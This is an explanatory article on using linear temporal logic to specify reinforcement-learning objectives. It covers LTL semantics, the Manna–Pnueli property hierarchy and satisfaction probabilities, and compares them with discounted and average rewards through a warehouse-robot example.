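# Linear temporal logic as a language for reinforcement-learning objectives

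## What is linear temporal logic for in reinforcement learning?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements on sequences of events, such as "always avoid the hazard" or "keep returning to the dock". It extends propositional logic, which has "and", "or" and "not", with a few operators that refer to time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act by trying actions and observing what follows. Researchers use LTL formulas to state what the agent should achieve. A formula is true or false of the agent's whole course of behaviour, and the agent's task is to make it true with the highest possible probability. Researchers more commonly define a task with a reward, a number that the agent receives after each step and whose total it tries to maximise.

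### Environments, policies and rewards

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) splits a reinforcement-learning problem into an environment and an objective. The environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, and a probability distribution over starting states. Adding a reward gives a Markov decision process (MDP), the field's standard mathematical model.

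For example, a robot in a small warehouse can be in one of four states: dock, aisle, shelf, or hazard, which is a wet patch of floor beside the aisle. The aisle lies between the dock and the shelf, and the robot starts at the dock. In each state it can wait, move out towards the shelf, or move back towards the dock. Every move succeeds except moving out from the aisle, when the robot reaches the shelf with probability 0.9 and slides onto the wet patch with probability 0.1. Any move from the wet patch returns it to the aisle.

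A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy chooses based only on the current state, possibly at random. For example, it might move out at the dock, move back at the shelf, and toss a coin to choose between the two in the aisle. Running a policy in the environment produces a trajectory, an infinite sequence of states and actions such as dock, out, aisle, out, shelf, back, aisle, back, dock, and so on. Each state-action-state step in a trajectory, such as (dock, out, aisle), is a transition.

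A Markov reward assigns a number R(s, a, s') to each transition and takes no account of anything earlier. The agent usually maximises the expected discounted sum

R(s0, a0, s1) + γ R(s1, a1, s2) + γ² R(s2, a2, s3) + …

where the discount γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so that later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot earns 1 on every transition that ends at the dock, with γ = 0.9. If it waits at the dock forever, it collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10.

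A limit-average reward uses the same kind of numbers but takes their long-run average per step. A robot that waits at the dock forever scores 1, even if it first idles in the aisle for a thousand steps, because a finite number of initial steps doesn't affect the limit.

A reward machine adds memory through a finite-state machine that reads the trajectory as it unfolds. The reward for a transition depends on both the transition and the machine's state. Deliveries need only two machine states, "empty" and "loaded". The machine starts in "empty" and switches to "loaded" when the robot reaches the shelf. When the robot next reaches the dock, the machine gives a reward of 1 and switches back. The transition from aisle to dock therefore earns 1 if the robot has visited the shelf since its last delivery, and 0 otherwise.

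The three schemes score the same behaviour quite differently:

| Trajectory | Markov reward for being at the dock, γ = 0.9 | Limit-average of the same reward | Delivery reward machine, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits at the dock forever | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Idles in the aisle for 1,000 steps, then waits at the dock forever | practically 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes round trips to the shelf and never slides | about 2.1 | 0.25 | about 2.1 |

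### Why single-step rewards are awkward

If the designer of the warehouse wanted deliveries, the Markov reward in the table is a mistake, because a robot that does nothing earns nearly five times as much as one that works. Choosing numbers that lead to the intended behaviour is called reward engineering. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, say that it is difficult in applied work and that this burden drew researchers to LTL. Control engineers had the same complaint about costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2011), in *Control of Markov Decision Processes from PCTL specifications*, observed that a cost function cannot easily describe many tasks in an MDP.

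Requirements about order show the difficulty. The robot should visit the shelf and then the dock, but a Markov reward has to assign the same number to the transition from aisle to dock whether or not the robot has been to the shelf. If that number is positive and the other transitions earn nothing, the robot can collect the reward repeatedly by stepping back and forth between dock and aisle. If the reward is instead for arriving at the shelf, the robot can do the same between shelf and aisle. No choice of numbers fully fixes this, because for any discounted Markov reward at least one of the best policies takes the same action every time it is in the same state. In the aisle such a policy always turns the same way, so it never makes repeated round trips between the shelf and the dock. By contrast, the best policy for an LTL formula in general depends on the history as well as the current state,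 as Yang and colleagues point out. A designer can get round the problem by adding "loaded" to the description of the state or by building the reward machine above, but both require someone to work out by hand what the agent needs to remember.

Discounting makes it hard to reward a robot for repeating a task forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, all the rewards the robot receives at the dock after its hundredth step add less than 0.0003 to a total that can reach 10. A robot that stops returning to the dock after a hundred steps therefore scores almost the same as one that keeps returning forever. Moving γ closer to 1 delays this effect but doesn't remove it.

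Averaging over the long run avoids that fading, but it can go wrong in another way. Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, considered a robot that must repeatedly gather and upload data at the lowest possible cost. The standard measure, average cost per step, is a poor guide here. If idling costs 1 per step and travelling costs 2, a robot that never moves has the lowest average cost per step, but it never uploads anything, so its cost per upload is infinite. Ding and colleagues instead used LTL to require repeated uploads and minimised the average cost between consecutive uploads.

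Other requirements should hold permanently, such as "never enter the hazard". A reward can only penalize entering it. With a penalty of 5, entering once cancels the reward from five deliveries made at the same moment, so a robot that expects enough deliveries in return will enter. A designer who means "never" has to find a penalty large enough to prevent this in every situation the robot may meet.

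Learning the reward from people instead of writing it down doesn't solve these problems. Subramani and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers trained a reward model from human judgements and used it to teach a simulated agent to do backflips. Many such models take a single transition as input and output a number, so using them assumes that a Markov reward can express the task.

Rewards still have advantages. Some algorithms for discounted rewards are proven to learn, with high probability, a policy whose expected return is close to the best possible. Yang and colleagues count such guarantees among the desirable properties of rewards, though they say rewards became the standard because they are versatile. Their paper is about how little of these guarantees carries over to LTL.

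### Three control tasks as formulas

An LTL formula is built from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is at the dock". Four temporal operators specify when a statement has to hold. G means always, from now on. F means eventually, at some step now or later. X means at the next step. U means until. For example, "dock U green" requires the robot to stay at the dock until a signal turns green, and the signal must turn green at some point.

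Yang and colleagues translate three classic exercises of control theory into this notation. In Cart-Pole, a pole stands on a cart by a hinge, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The formula is

G up

which is true if the pole is up at every step. One fall, however late, makes it false. In Mountain-Car, a car in a valley has too weak an engine to drive straight up the hill and must rock back and forth to gain speed. The formula is

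F goal

which is true if the car ever reaches the goal. It makes no difference whether the car needs a hundred steps or a million. A common reward for the same exercise is −1 on every step until the car arrives, so the usual version of the task includes a demand for speed that the formula leaves out.

In pendulum swing-up, the pendulum starts by hanging down, and the agent has to swing it upright and hold it there. "Always up" is false from the first step, and a single pass through the top would satisfy "eventually up". The task needs both operators:

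F G up

From some step onwards, the pendulum is up at every step. The agent may fail any finite number of times before that.

The order of the operators matters. G F up means that at every step the pendulum is up now or will be up later, so a pendulum that spins forever satisfies it, though it never stays upright. Control engineers use F G to express stability, a condition that the system reaches and then keeps, and G F to express surveillance, a place that the robot visits again and again. The warehouse requirement, which was so hard to put into numbers for single transitions, can be written as the short formula "G F shelf ∧ G F dock" (∧ is "and"). It requires the robot to keep returning to both places forever, which it can do only by travelling between them.

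### From verifying programs to training agents

Pnueli studied programs that are meant to run indefinitely, such as operating systems. The natural requirements for these programs concern the whole run rather than a final output. For example, every request must eventually get an answer, and two processes must never write to the same file at once. Computer scientists later developed model checking, in which an algorithm takes a formula and a model of a fixed system and determines whether every possible run of the system satisfies the formula.

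Roboticists turned this into a control problem, in which the task is to choose behaviour that satisfies the formula. Early methods assumed that each action had one known outcome, or a set of possible outcomes without probabilities. Real robots slip and misread their sensors, so from about 2009 several groups added probabilities to their models. Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2009), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Control of a Stochastic System from LTL Specifications*, divided the state space of a continuous, noisy system into regions, built an MDP from them, and used a method resembling model checking to find a run that satisfies an LTL formula. Their 2011 paper worked directly on MDPs with a related logic, probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), whose formulas can contain probability thresholds, as in "reach A and then B with probability greater than 0.9".

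In the same year, *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) gave a method for arbitrary LTL formulas. Their robot picks up and delivers items in an indoor environment. A move may take it to the wrong place, and an item may be missing when the robot enters the room. Given the probabilities of these events, the method finds the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. Ding and colleagues valued full LTL mainly for tasks that a robot performs repeatedly, such as surveillance, and conceded that it takes more computation than the fragment of PCTL they had used before.

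All of this work assumed that the engineer knows the transition probabilities. Two papers from 2014 used reinforcement learning to remove that assumption. In *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) had the agent estimate the probabilities from its own experience and improve its policy as the estimates improved. They proved that after a limited number of observations, the policy's probability of success within a fixed number of steps is, with high probability, close to the best possible. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) translated the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that follows the trajectory. They derived positive and negative rewards from the automaton's states, so that an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm could learn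 the policy. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability one, their method finds such a policy, provided that the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. They tested it on a grid world and on the traffic lights of a small road network.

### Propositions, formula and score

The formula "F G up" gives a learning agent an objective only once someone has defined when "up" is true. In a simulator, that may mean an angle below some threshold. On a real machine, it may mean the output of a camera and an image classifier, which can be wrong. Yang and colleagues specify this separately, with a labelling function that maps each state to the propositions that hold there. Subramani and colleagues need no labelling function because they use the transitions themselves as the atomic propositions. This suits a mathematical comparison but would make formulas very long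 in practice.

Even with a perfect label for "up", a designer can write the wrong formula. If they write G F up when they mean F G up, the agent may learn to spin the pendulum instead of holding it upright.

An objective also needs a rule that turns the formula's truth into a score. The standard rule uses the satisfaction probability, the chance that a trajectory produced by the policy makes the formula true. In the data-gathering problem, Ding and colleagues instead admitted only policies that satisfy the formula with probability one and ranked those by cost, while Fu and Topcu counted success within a fixed number of steps. The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose the warehouse robot must keep visiting the shelf and the dock forever and never touch the hazard: G F shelf ∧ G F dock ∧ G ¬hazard, where ¬ is "not". Each trip out carries a one-in-ten risk of sliding into the hazard, so a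 robot that keeps making trips will eventually slide with probability one. The satisfaction probability is therefore zero for every policy. A robot that averages nine safe trips before its first slide gets the same score as one that never leaves the dock, although a rule that counted safe deliveries would distinguish them.

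## How does a formula judge an infinite trajectory?

An LTL formula has a truth value at every step of a trajectory. If a robot is at the dock at steps 0 and 2 but not at step 1, then "the robot is at the dock" is true at step 0 and false at step 1, while "the robot will be at the dock at the next step" is false at step 0 and true at step 1. The value of a longer formula at a given step is defined by the values of its parts at that step and later ones. A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

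### Grammar and truth conditions

Formulas start from a finite set of atomic propositions. Each atomic proposition is a formula, and if φ and ψ are formulas, so are

¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, φ ∨ ψ, X φ and φ U ψ

where ∨ is "or". For a fixed trajectory and a step t, the truth conditions are:

- An atomic proposition is true at t if it holds at step t.
- ¬φ is true at t if φ is false at t.
- φ ∧ ψ is true at t if both parts are true at t, and φ ∨ ψ if at least one is.
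- X φ is true at t if φ is true at t + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at t if there is a step k ≥ t at which ψ is true, and φ is true at every step from t up to but not including k.

Manna and Pnueli number the steps this way in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (1990). Yang and colleagues instead delete the first t steps and check whether the rest satisfies the formula, which gives the same answers.

In the rule for U, the step k may equal t, so if ψ is true at step t, then φ U ψ is also true at step t, whether or not φ is. In general, φ only has to be true before step k and may be false at step k.

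The other two temporal operators are abbreviations. Let "true" stand for some formula that holds at every step, such as dock ∨ ¬dock. Then

F φ = true U φ

G φ = ¬F ¬φ

The first definition requires φ to be true at some step k ≥ t and "true" to be true at every step before k. The latter always holds, so only the condition on φ matters. The second definition requires that φ is never false from step t onwards, which means that it is true at every one of those steps. Both operators count the present as part of the future, so F dock is true for a robot that is at the dock now and never comes back.

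An implication φ → ψ is short for ¬φ ∨ ψ, so it is true whenever φ is false. G, F, X and ¬ apply only to the shortest formula that follows them. "G dock → X lab" therefore means that if the robot stays at the dock forever, it is at the lab at the next step. With parentheses, G(dock → X lab) means that whenever the robot is at the dock, it is at the lab at the next step.

### Transitions or labels as atoms

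These rules don't specify what the atomic propositions are. Subramani and colleagues use transitions (s, a, s'), so the only true proposition at each step is the transition the agent makes. Similarly, Manna and Pnueli allow states to serve as propositions in systems with finitely many states. If the only states are a, b and c, then ¬a means the same as b ∨ c.

The warehouse robot has four states and three actions, which makes 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 possible atoms. None of them means "at the dock". That statement abbreviates a disjunction, a chain of atoms joined by "or", of all the transitions that start at the dock:

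(dock, wait, dock) ∨ (dock, wait, aisle) ∨ … ∨ (dock, back, hazard)

Only three of the twelve can occur, one for each action. The requirement G F shelf ∧ G F dock ∧ G ¬hazard becomes a formula with 36 atoms. In a warehouse with a hundred states, "at the dock" alone would take 300 atoms.

Yang and colleagues use a labelling function, which gives each state a set of propositions and keeps the formula short. The set can be empty, as it might be for the aisle, or have several members, as it would if the dock were also a charging point. The specification consists of the labelling function and the formula. For a new building, the designer writes a new labelling function and keeps "G F shelf ∧ G F dock" as it is. A formula written in terms of transitions has to change whenever someone adds a state or an action.

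Labels lose detail because no formula can distinguish two states with the same labels, and labels on states don't record actions. "Never move out from the aisle" is easy to state with transitions, by forbidding the four atoms that begin with aisle and out. With labels, the labelling function would have to take transitions as input instead of states, or the state would have to record the last action.

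Within one fixed environment, formulas over transitions can express everything that formulas over labels can, because we can replace each label with the disjunction of the transitions that carry it. The two papers differ here because they address different questions. Subramani and colleagues compare what LTL and other formalisms can express in each given environment, so a formula can be specific to one environment. Yang and colleagues ask whether an agent can learn to satisfy a given formula in every environment, so the formula has to make sense in all of them.

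### A repeating trajectory, operator by operator

Suppose a courier robot travels between a dock and a laboratory, and its trajectory has the labels

dock, lab, dock, lab, dock, lab, …

without end. It is at the dock at every even step, starting with step 0, and at the lab at every odd step. The label "hazard" never occurs.

Checking a formula on this infinite trajectory takes a finite amount of work, because the future from any even step is the same as from step 0, and the future from any odd step is the same as from step 1. Each formula therefore has one truth value for all even steps and one for all odd steps, and its value on the trajectory is the one for even steps.

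| Formula | Even steps | Odd steps | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬hazard | true | true | The hazard never occurs |
| **G ¬hazard** | true | true | ¬hazard is true at every step |
| **F lab** | true | true | The lab is at most one step away |
| **X lab** | true | false | The lab follows the dock, and the dock follows the lab |
| F dock | true | true | The dock is at most one step away |
| **G F dock** | true | true | F dock is true at every step |
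| G lab | false | false | From any step, the robot is back at the dock within one step |
| **F G lab** | false | false | There is no step at which G lab is true |
| dock → X lab | true | true | At even steps X lab is true; at odd steps dock is false |
| **G(dock → X lab)** | true | true | dock → X lab is true at every step |

The trajectory satisfies all six formulas in bold except F G lab. To evaluate that formula, we start with the inner part, G lab, which is true at step t only if the robot is at the lab at t and at every later step. The robot is away from the lab at even steps, and either t or t + 1 is even, so G lab is false at every step. F G lab requires G lab to be true at some step, so it is false too.

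The trajectory satisfies "X lab" because the formula is true at step 0, even though it is false at half of all steps. Without G or F in front, such a formula constrains only the beginning of the trajectory. Likewise, "dock → X lab" without the G would require a correct move only at step 0.

In a random environment, a trajectory may not repeat itself, in which case we can't make a table of this kind. The truth conditions still make every formula either true or false on that trajectory, but finding the probability that a formula is true requires other methods.

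### G F against F G

Written out in terms of steps, the two orders are:

- G F φ: for every step t there is a step k ≥ t at which φ is true.
- F G φ: there is a step t such that φ is true at every step k ≥ t.

In G F φ, k can depend on t, so φ must be true at infinitely many steps but may also be false at infinitely many. In F G φ, φ must hold at every step from a single t onward, so it can be false at only finitely many steps. F G φ therefore implies G F φ, but the converse fails because the courier satisfies G F lab and not F G lab.

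Negating a G F formula gives an F G formula, and vice versa. For example, ¬G F dock means that the robot visits the dock only finitely often, so from some step on it is never there, which is F G ¬dock. Putting more F and G operators in front of either form doesn't change its meaning. F G F dock means that from some step on the robot keeps returning to the dock, which is equivalent to G F dock.

G F also does not distribute over "and". The courier satisfies G F dock ∧ G F lab but violates G F (dock ∧ lab), which requires it to be in both places at once, infinitely often.

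### Until and weak until

U ("until") requires its second part to eventually come true, so a robot that waits at the dock forever violates "dock U green" if the signal never turns green, even though the robot did nothing wrong.

Weak until, written W, drops that requirement:

φ W ψ = G φ ∨ (φ U ψ)

The patient robot satisfies "dock W green" through the first half of the disjunction. A robot that leaves before the signal turns green violates both versions. Manna and Pnueli call W "unless", and it suits rules about precedence. For example, ¬dock W shelf means that the robot doesn't go to the dock before it visits the shelf. A robot that visits neither place satisfies this formula, whereas ¬dock U shelf would require it to reach the shelf.

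U can also be defined in terms of W, since φ U ψ is equivalent to (φ W ψ) ∧ F ψ. The first conjunct is true if nothing goes wrong before ψ holds, and the second is true if ψ eventually holds. Manna and Pnueli use this example to illustrate Leslie Lamport's earlier distinction between safety (something bad never happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). Formally, a property is a liveness property if every finite sequence can be extended to an infinite one that satisfies it. Every property of infinite sequences is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

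### The seven classes

By this definition F dock, G F dock and F G dock are all liveness properties, although the first needs only one visit, the second needs infinitely many, and the third needs the robot to eventually stay there forever. Manna and Pnueli proposed a finer classification, which they hoped would also serve as a checklist for people writing specifications. Someone might, for example, forbid two processes from using a resource at the same time but forget to require that either ever gets to use it.

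The classification is based on a trajectory's prefixes, where a prefix is everything up to some step. Any rule that divides finite sequences into good and bad ones, such as "good if it ends at the dock", gives four natural requirements for an infinite trajectory: all its prefixes are good, at least one is, infinitely many are, or all but finitely many are. For the dock rule, these correspond to G dock, F dock, G F dock and F G dock, respectively. The courier's prefixes end alternately at the dock and at the lab, so its trajectory satisfies F dock and G F dock but not G dock or F G dock.

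A rule may also depend on the whole prefix, such as "good if every visit to the lab so far came after a visit to the dock". *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026), a paper on building controllers from specifications, uses an existing notation based on this idea, called LTLf+. In LTLf+, a formula in a separate logic for finite sequences defines which prefixes are good.

| Class | When a trajectory satisfies the formula | Example |
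|---|---|---|
| Finitary | The first H steps decide, for some fixed H | dock ∧ X lab |
| Guarantee | At least one prefix is good | F lab |
| Safety | All prefixes are good | G ¬hazard |
| Obligation | An and/or combination of guarantee and safety conditions holds | F lab ∧ G ¬hazard |
| Recurrence | Infinitely many prefixes are good | G F dock |
| Persistence | All but finitely many prefixes are good | F G lab |
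| Reactivity | An and/or combination of recurrence and persistence conditions holds | G F dock ∧ F G ¬hazard |

The list of seven classes follows Yang and colleagues. Manna and Pnueli's paper has six classes and uses "finitary" differently, for a set of finite sequences.

Spot's *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a guide to a software tool that sorts formulas into these classes, includes the seventh class but does not name it.

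**Finitary** formulas are the only ones that can always be decided within a known number of steps. For example, dock ∧ X lab is either proven or refuted after two steps. Goals with fixed deadlines are also finitary, so "reach the lab within three steps" can be written as lab ∨ X lab ∨ X X lab ∨ X X X lab. Such formulas quickly grow long because LTL has no operator that takes a number. Yang and colleagues note that "a holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms.

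When a **guarantee** formula is true, a finite prefix of the trajectory always proves it. One visit to the lab proves F lab, but a million steps without a visit don't refute it, because the robot might arrive at the next step. A prefix can refute some guarantee formulas on some of the trajectories that violate them. For example, dock U green is refuted if the robot leaves the dock before the green signal. But if the robot waits there forever and the signal never comes, no prefix shows that the formula is false.

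If a **safety** formula is false on a trajectory, some finite prefix refutes it. For example, a single slide onto the wet patch refutes G ¬hazard, but a finite prefix without a slide, however long, doesn't prove the formula true. The negation of a safety formula is always a guarantee formula, and vice versa. A formula's class depends on which trajectories satisfy it, not on which operators it contains. Weak until is a safety formula even though its definition contains U, because any violation shows up at a particular step.

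A formula that is both a guarantee and a safety formula is finitary, meaning that a single deadline H is enough to decide it on every trajectory. Each trajectory has a finite prefix that settles the formula. If no single deadline worked for all of them, there would be undecided prefixes of every length. Because only finitely many combinations of labels are possible at each step, there would then be an infinite sequence whose prefixes are all undecided. But the formula is either true or false of that sequence, and in either case some prefix would have settled it, which is a contradiction.

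No finite prefix of a trajectory can prove or disprove a recurrence formula such as G F dock or a persistence formula such as F G lab. Whatever the courier has done so far, it satisfies G F dock if it stays at the dock from now on and violates the formula if it stays at the lab.

Each class contains the simpler ones. For instance, F lab is also a recurrence formula, because once a prefix contains a visit to the lab, all longer prefixes do too, so "at least one prefix contains a visit" is equivalent to "infinitely many prefixes contain a visit". Obligation formulas are exactly those that belong to both recurrence and persistence. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* states that one fragment of LTLf+ defines exactly the obligation properties. The top class, reactivity, covers all of LTL. *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) cites an earlier result that every formula,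 however deeply nested, has an equivalent in this class.

A small change in a requirement can move it from one class to another. Manna and Pnueli give five versions of the demand that a system respond to a stimulus. For a robot that people can call to the dock, they are:

- call → F dock (guarantee): if there is a call at step 0, the robot visits the dock at some point.
- F call → F(call ∧ F dock) (obligation): if anyone ever calls, at least one call leads to a visit.
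- G(call → F dock) (recurrence): every call leads to a visit, though one visit can answer any number of earlier calls.
- G(call → F G dock) (persistence): after any call, the robot eventually comes to the dock and stays for good.
- G F call → G F dock (reactivity): if the calls never stop, neither do the visits.

The last version lets the robot ignore any finite number of calls. Manna and Pnueli warn against taking this too literally. No system can wait to see whether the calls will go on forever before it decides to respond, so a sensible design tries to answer every call.

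Some classes are much more common in practice than others. Spot sorts 55 LTL patterns that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998, placing each in the most specific class that fits. Of these, 37 are safety formulas, 12 are recurrence, two are obligation, two are reactivity, one is guarantee, one is persistence, and none are finitary.

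## How does satisfaction become an objective that ranks policies?

In a random environment, a policy can produce different trajectories, and a formula may be true of some and false of others. We can rank policies by their satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a trajectory produced by the policy satisfies the formula.

### The value of a policy

For a trajectory ξ, let φ(ξ) be 1 if the formula φ is true of ξ and 0 if it is false. Subramani and colleagues define the value of a policy π as

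J(π) = E[φ(ξ)]

where E is the expected value, an average over the trajectories that π can produce in which likelier trajectories count for more. Because φ(ξ) is always 1 or 0, this average is a probability:

J(π) = 1 × P(φ is true of ξ) + 0 × P(φ is false of ξ) = P(φ is true of ξ)

A policy ranks above another if its J is higher, and the two tie if their values are equal.

Suppose the warehouse robot has to reach the shelf and never touch the wet patch, written F shelf ∧ G ¬hazard. If it goes straight to the shelf and stays there, it succeeds unless it slides on the way, so J is 0.9. If it waits at the dock forever, J is 0. A third policy also stays at the shelf once it arrives, but tosses a coin in the aisle and goes back to the dock on tails. It eventually gets heads and then reaches the shelf with probability 0.9, so its J is also 0.9.

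Yang and colleagues use one definition for formulas and rewards. An objective assigns a number to each trajectory, and the value of a policy, J, is the expected number. For a discounted reward, the number is the discounted sum. For a formula, it is 1 if the trajectory satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so J is the probability of satisfaction. Two policies with the same expected reward can differ in risk, for example if one always gets 5 and the other gets 0 or 10 with equal probability. Two policies with the same J for a formula can't differ in this way, because J fixes the chances of both outcomes.

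### Why the probability exists

The randomness comes from the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's transitions. For a known starting state, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the probability of a finite prefix as the product, over all its steps, of the probability that the policy chooses the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state. When the coin-tossing robot leaves the dock, the prefix "dock, out, aisle, out, shelf" has probability 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the starting state is fixed and neither the policy nor the environment involves chance, only one trajectory is possible and J is either 0 or 1.

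This product doesn't directly give the probability of a formula such as G F dock, which depends on the whole infinite trajectory. The product often shrinks towards zero as a trajectory gets longer, so a single infinite trajectory typically has probability zero. Adding up the probabilities of the satisfying trajectories would then give zero even for a formula that is certain to be true.

Probability theory avoids this problem by assigning probabilities to sets of trajectories. It starts with cylinder sets, each of which contains all infinite trajectories that begin with a given prefix and has the same probability as that prefix. These values determine a unique probability for every measurable set, meaning every set that we can build from cylinder sets by taking complements and countable unions and intersections. *Probabilistic Obstruction Temporal Logic* (2024) notes that some sets of paths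 are not measurable, so an arbitrary condition on trajectories might not have a probability.

Every LTL formula does have one. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, credit the proof to Moshe Vardi, who published it in 1985. The truth conditions show why it works. The set of trajectories on which an atomic proposition is true at step t is a union of finitely many cylinder sets. For longer formulas:

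- The set for ¬φ at step t is the complement of the set for φ.
- The set for φ ∧ ψ is the intersection of the two sets, and the set for φ ∨ ψ is their union.
- The set for X φ at step t is the set for φ at step t + 1.
- The set for φ U ψ is a union with one member for each possible k in the truth condition for U, and each member is an intersection of finitely many sets.

Each rule turns measurable sets into another measurable set, so building up from the atomic propositions to the whole formula shows that the set of satisfying trajectories is measurable. Only the last rule combines infinitely many sets, and the result is still measurable because there are countably many of them.

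The same construction expresses some probabilities as limits. The probability of F shelf is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the robot reaches the shelf within n steps. The probability of G ¬hazard is the limit of the probability that the robot avoids the hazard for n steps.

Vardi's result also covers policies that depend on the history. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis call such a policy a scheduler, because it makes the choices that a program leaves open, such as which process runs next. They count a program as correct only if it satisfies the formula with probability one under every scheduler, whereas a learning agent needs only one good policy.

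### A small chance of failure at every step

Subramani and colleagues use an environment with two states, s0 and sA, to show how J responds to small changes in a policy. The agent starts in s0. One action keeps it there, and another takes it to sA, which it can never leave. The policy takes the second action with probability α at every step. The formula is G ¬sA, which means "never be in sA".

After t steps, the agent is still in s0 with probability (1 − α)^t. If α = 0, this probability is 1 for every t, so J = 1. If α is greater than 0, it shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the one trajectory on which the agent stays in s0 forever has probability zero, and J = 0. With α = 0.001, for example, the probability of still being in s0 is 0.37 after 1,000 steps and 0.00005 after 10,000.

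J therefore jumps from 1 to 0 as soon as α rises above zero, however slightly. A discounted reward changes gradually instead. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every transition that starts in s0. Its expected discounted sum is

1 + γ(1 − α) + γ²(1 − α)² + … = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − α))

Multiplying this by 1 − γ gives a score of 1 to an agent that never leaves s0:

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − α))

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, this is 0.01 / 0.01099, or about 0.91.

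| α | Average number of steps in s0 | J for G ¬sA | Discounted score, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The discounted score is also a probability. If the trial ends with probability 1 − γ at every step, starting with step 0, the score is the chance that the agent is still in s0 when the trial ends. With γ = 0.99, the trial ends after 99 steps on average, so a failure that takes 1,000 steps on average would usually come after the trial has ended. J has no such cut-off, so it is 0 if the failure is certain to happen eventually, however long it takes.

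Which score is more useful depends on how long the system will run. With α = 0.001, a robot that runs for 100 steps has a 0.90 probability of never failing, so 0.91 is a fair summary and 0 is misleading. A robot that runs for 10,000 steps will almost certainly fail, so 0 is much more accurate.

Raising γ brings the two scores closer together for a given α. At γ = 0.999999, the policy with α = 0.001 gets a discounted score of 0.001. But for any fixed γ below 1, a policy with a small enough α still scores close to 1, so no single discount reproduces the jump. Subramani and colleagues use this to prove that LTL can rank policies in ways that discounted rewards cannot.

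The jump causes a problem for the many learning agents that explore by occasionally taking a random action. In the two-state environment, α is always above zero for such an agent, so J is 0 throughout training. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.0001 makes the agent last a thousand times longer on average but doesn't change J.

For formulas that require something to happen eventually, the jump can be upward instead. Suppose that each time the warehouse robot is in the aisle, it moves out with probability p and otherwise returns to the dock. As before, it stays at the shelf once it arrives. For F shelf ∧ G ¬hazard, J is 0 if p = 0 and 0.9 for every p above 0. If p is one in a million, the robot goes back and forth between the dock and the aisle for two million steps on average before it heads for the shelf, and J is still 0.9.

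A tiny change in the environment's transition probabilities can have the same effect, which makes it hard to guarantee that an agent has learned a good policy from limited experience.

### When a policy needs memory

Subramani and colleagues consider only stationary policies because common algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, produce such policies. Yang and colleagues also allow policies that depend on the history, which some formulas require.

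An environment with a single state is enough to show the difference. There are two actions, a and b, and both lead back to the same state. The formula is a ∧ X b, which means "take a first and b second". A stationary policy takes a with the same probability p at every step, so

J = p(1 − p)

J is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. If the policy always takes the same action, J is 0. A policy that remembers whether it has taken its first step can take a at step 0 and b from then on, which gives J = 1.

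The gap between stationary policies and policies with memory can be even wider. Suppose the agent has to alternate between actions a and b forever, which the formula G(a → X b) ∧ G(b → X a) expresses. A stationary policy that picks a with probability p alternates correctly for the first 2n steps with probability 2(p(1 − p))^n. This is at most 2 × (1/4)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so every stationary policy has J = 0. A policy that remembers its last action and always takes the other one has J = 1.

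Some formulas have no best stationary policy. One example is a ∧ F b, "take a first and b at some point". Suppose a stationary policy takes a with probability p at each step and b otherwise. If p is below 1, the agent starts with a with probability p and is then certain to take b eventually, so J = p. If p = 1, the agent never takes b, and J drops to 0. Stationary policies can therefore get as close to J = 1 as we like without reaching it, while a policy with memory reaches it by taking a and then b. Definitions of the best achievable value have to allow for such cases. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses the supremum, the smallest number that no policy's satisfaction probability exceeds.

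An agent doesn't always need memory. It can satisfy G F a ∧ G F b, "keep taking both actions", by tossing a coin at every step, since it will then take each action infinitely often with probability one. Similarly, the warehouse robot that tosses a coin in the aisle satisfies G F shelf ∧ G F dock with probability one, provided that it turns back at the shelf and the formula doesn't forbid the wet patch. Random choices work for these formulas because they set no order or deadline for when each event must happen. Random choices fail for a ∧ X b because one wrong action at the start violates the formula.

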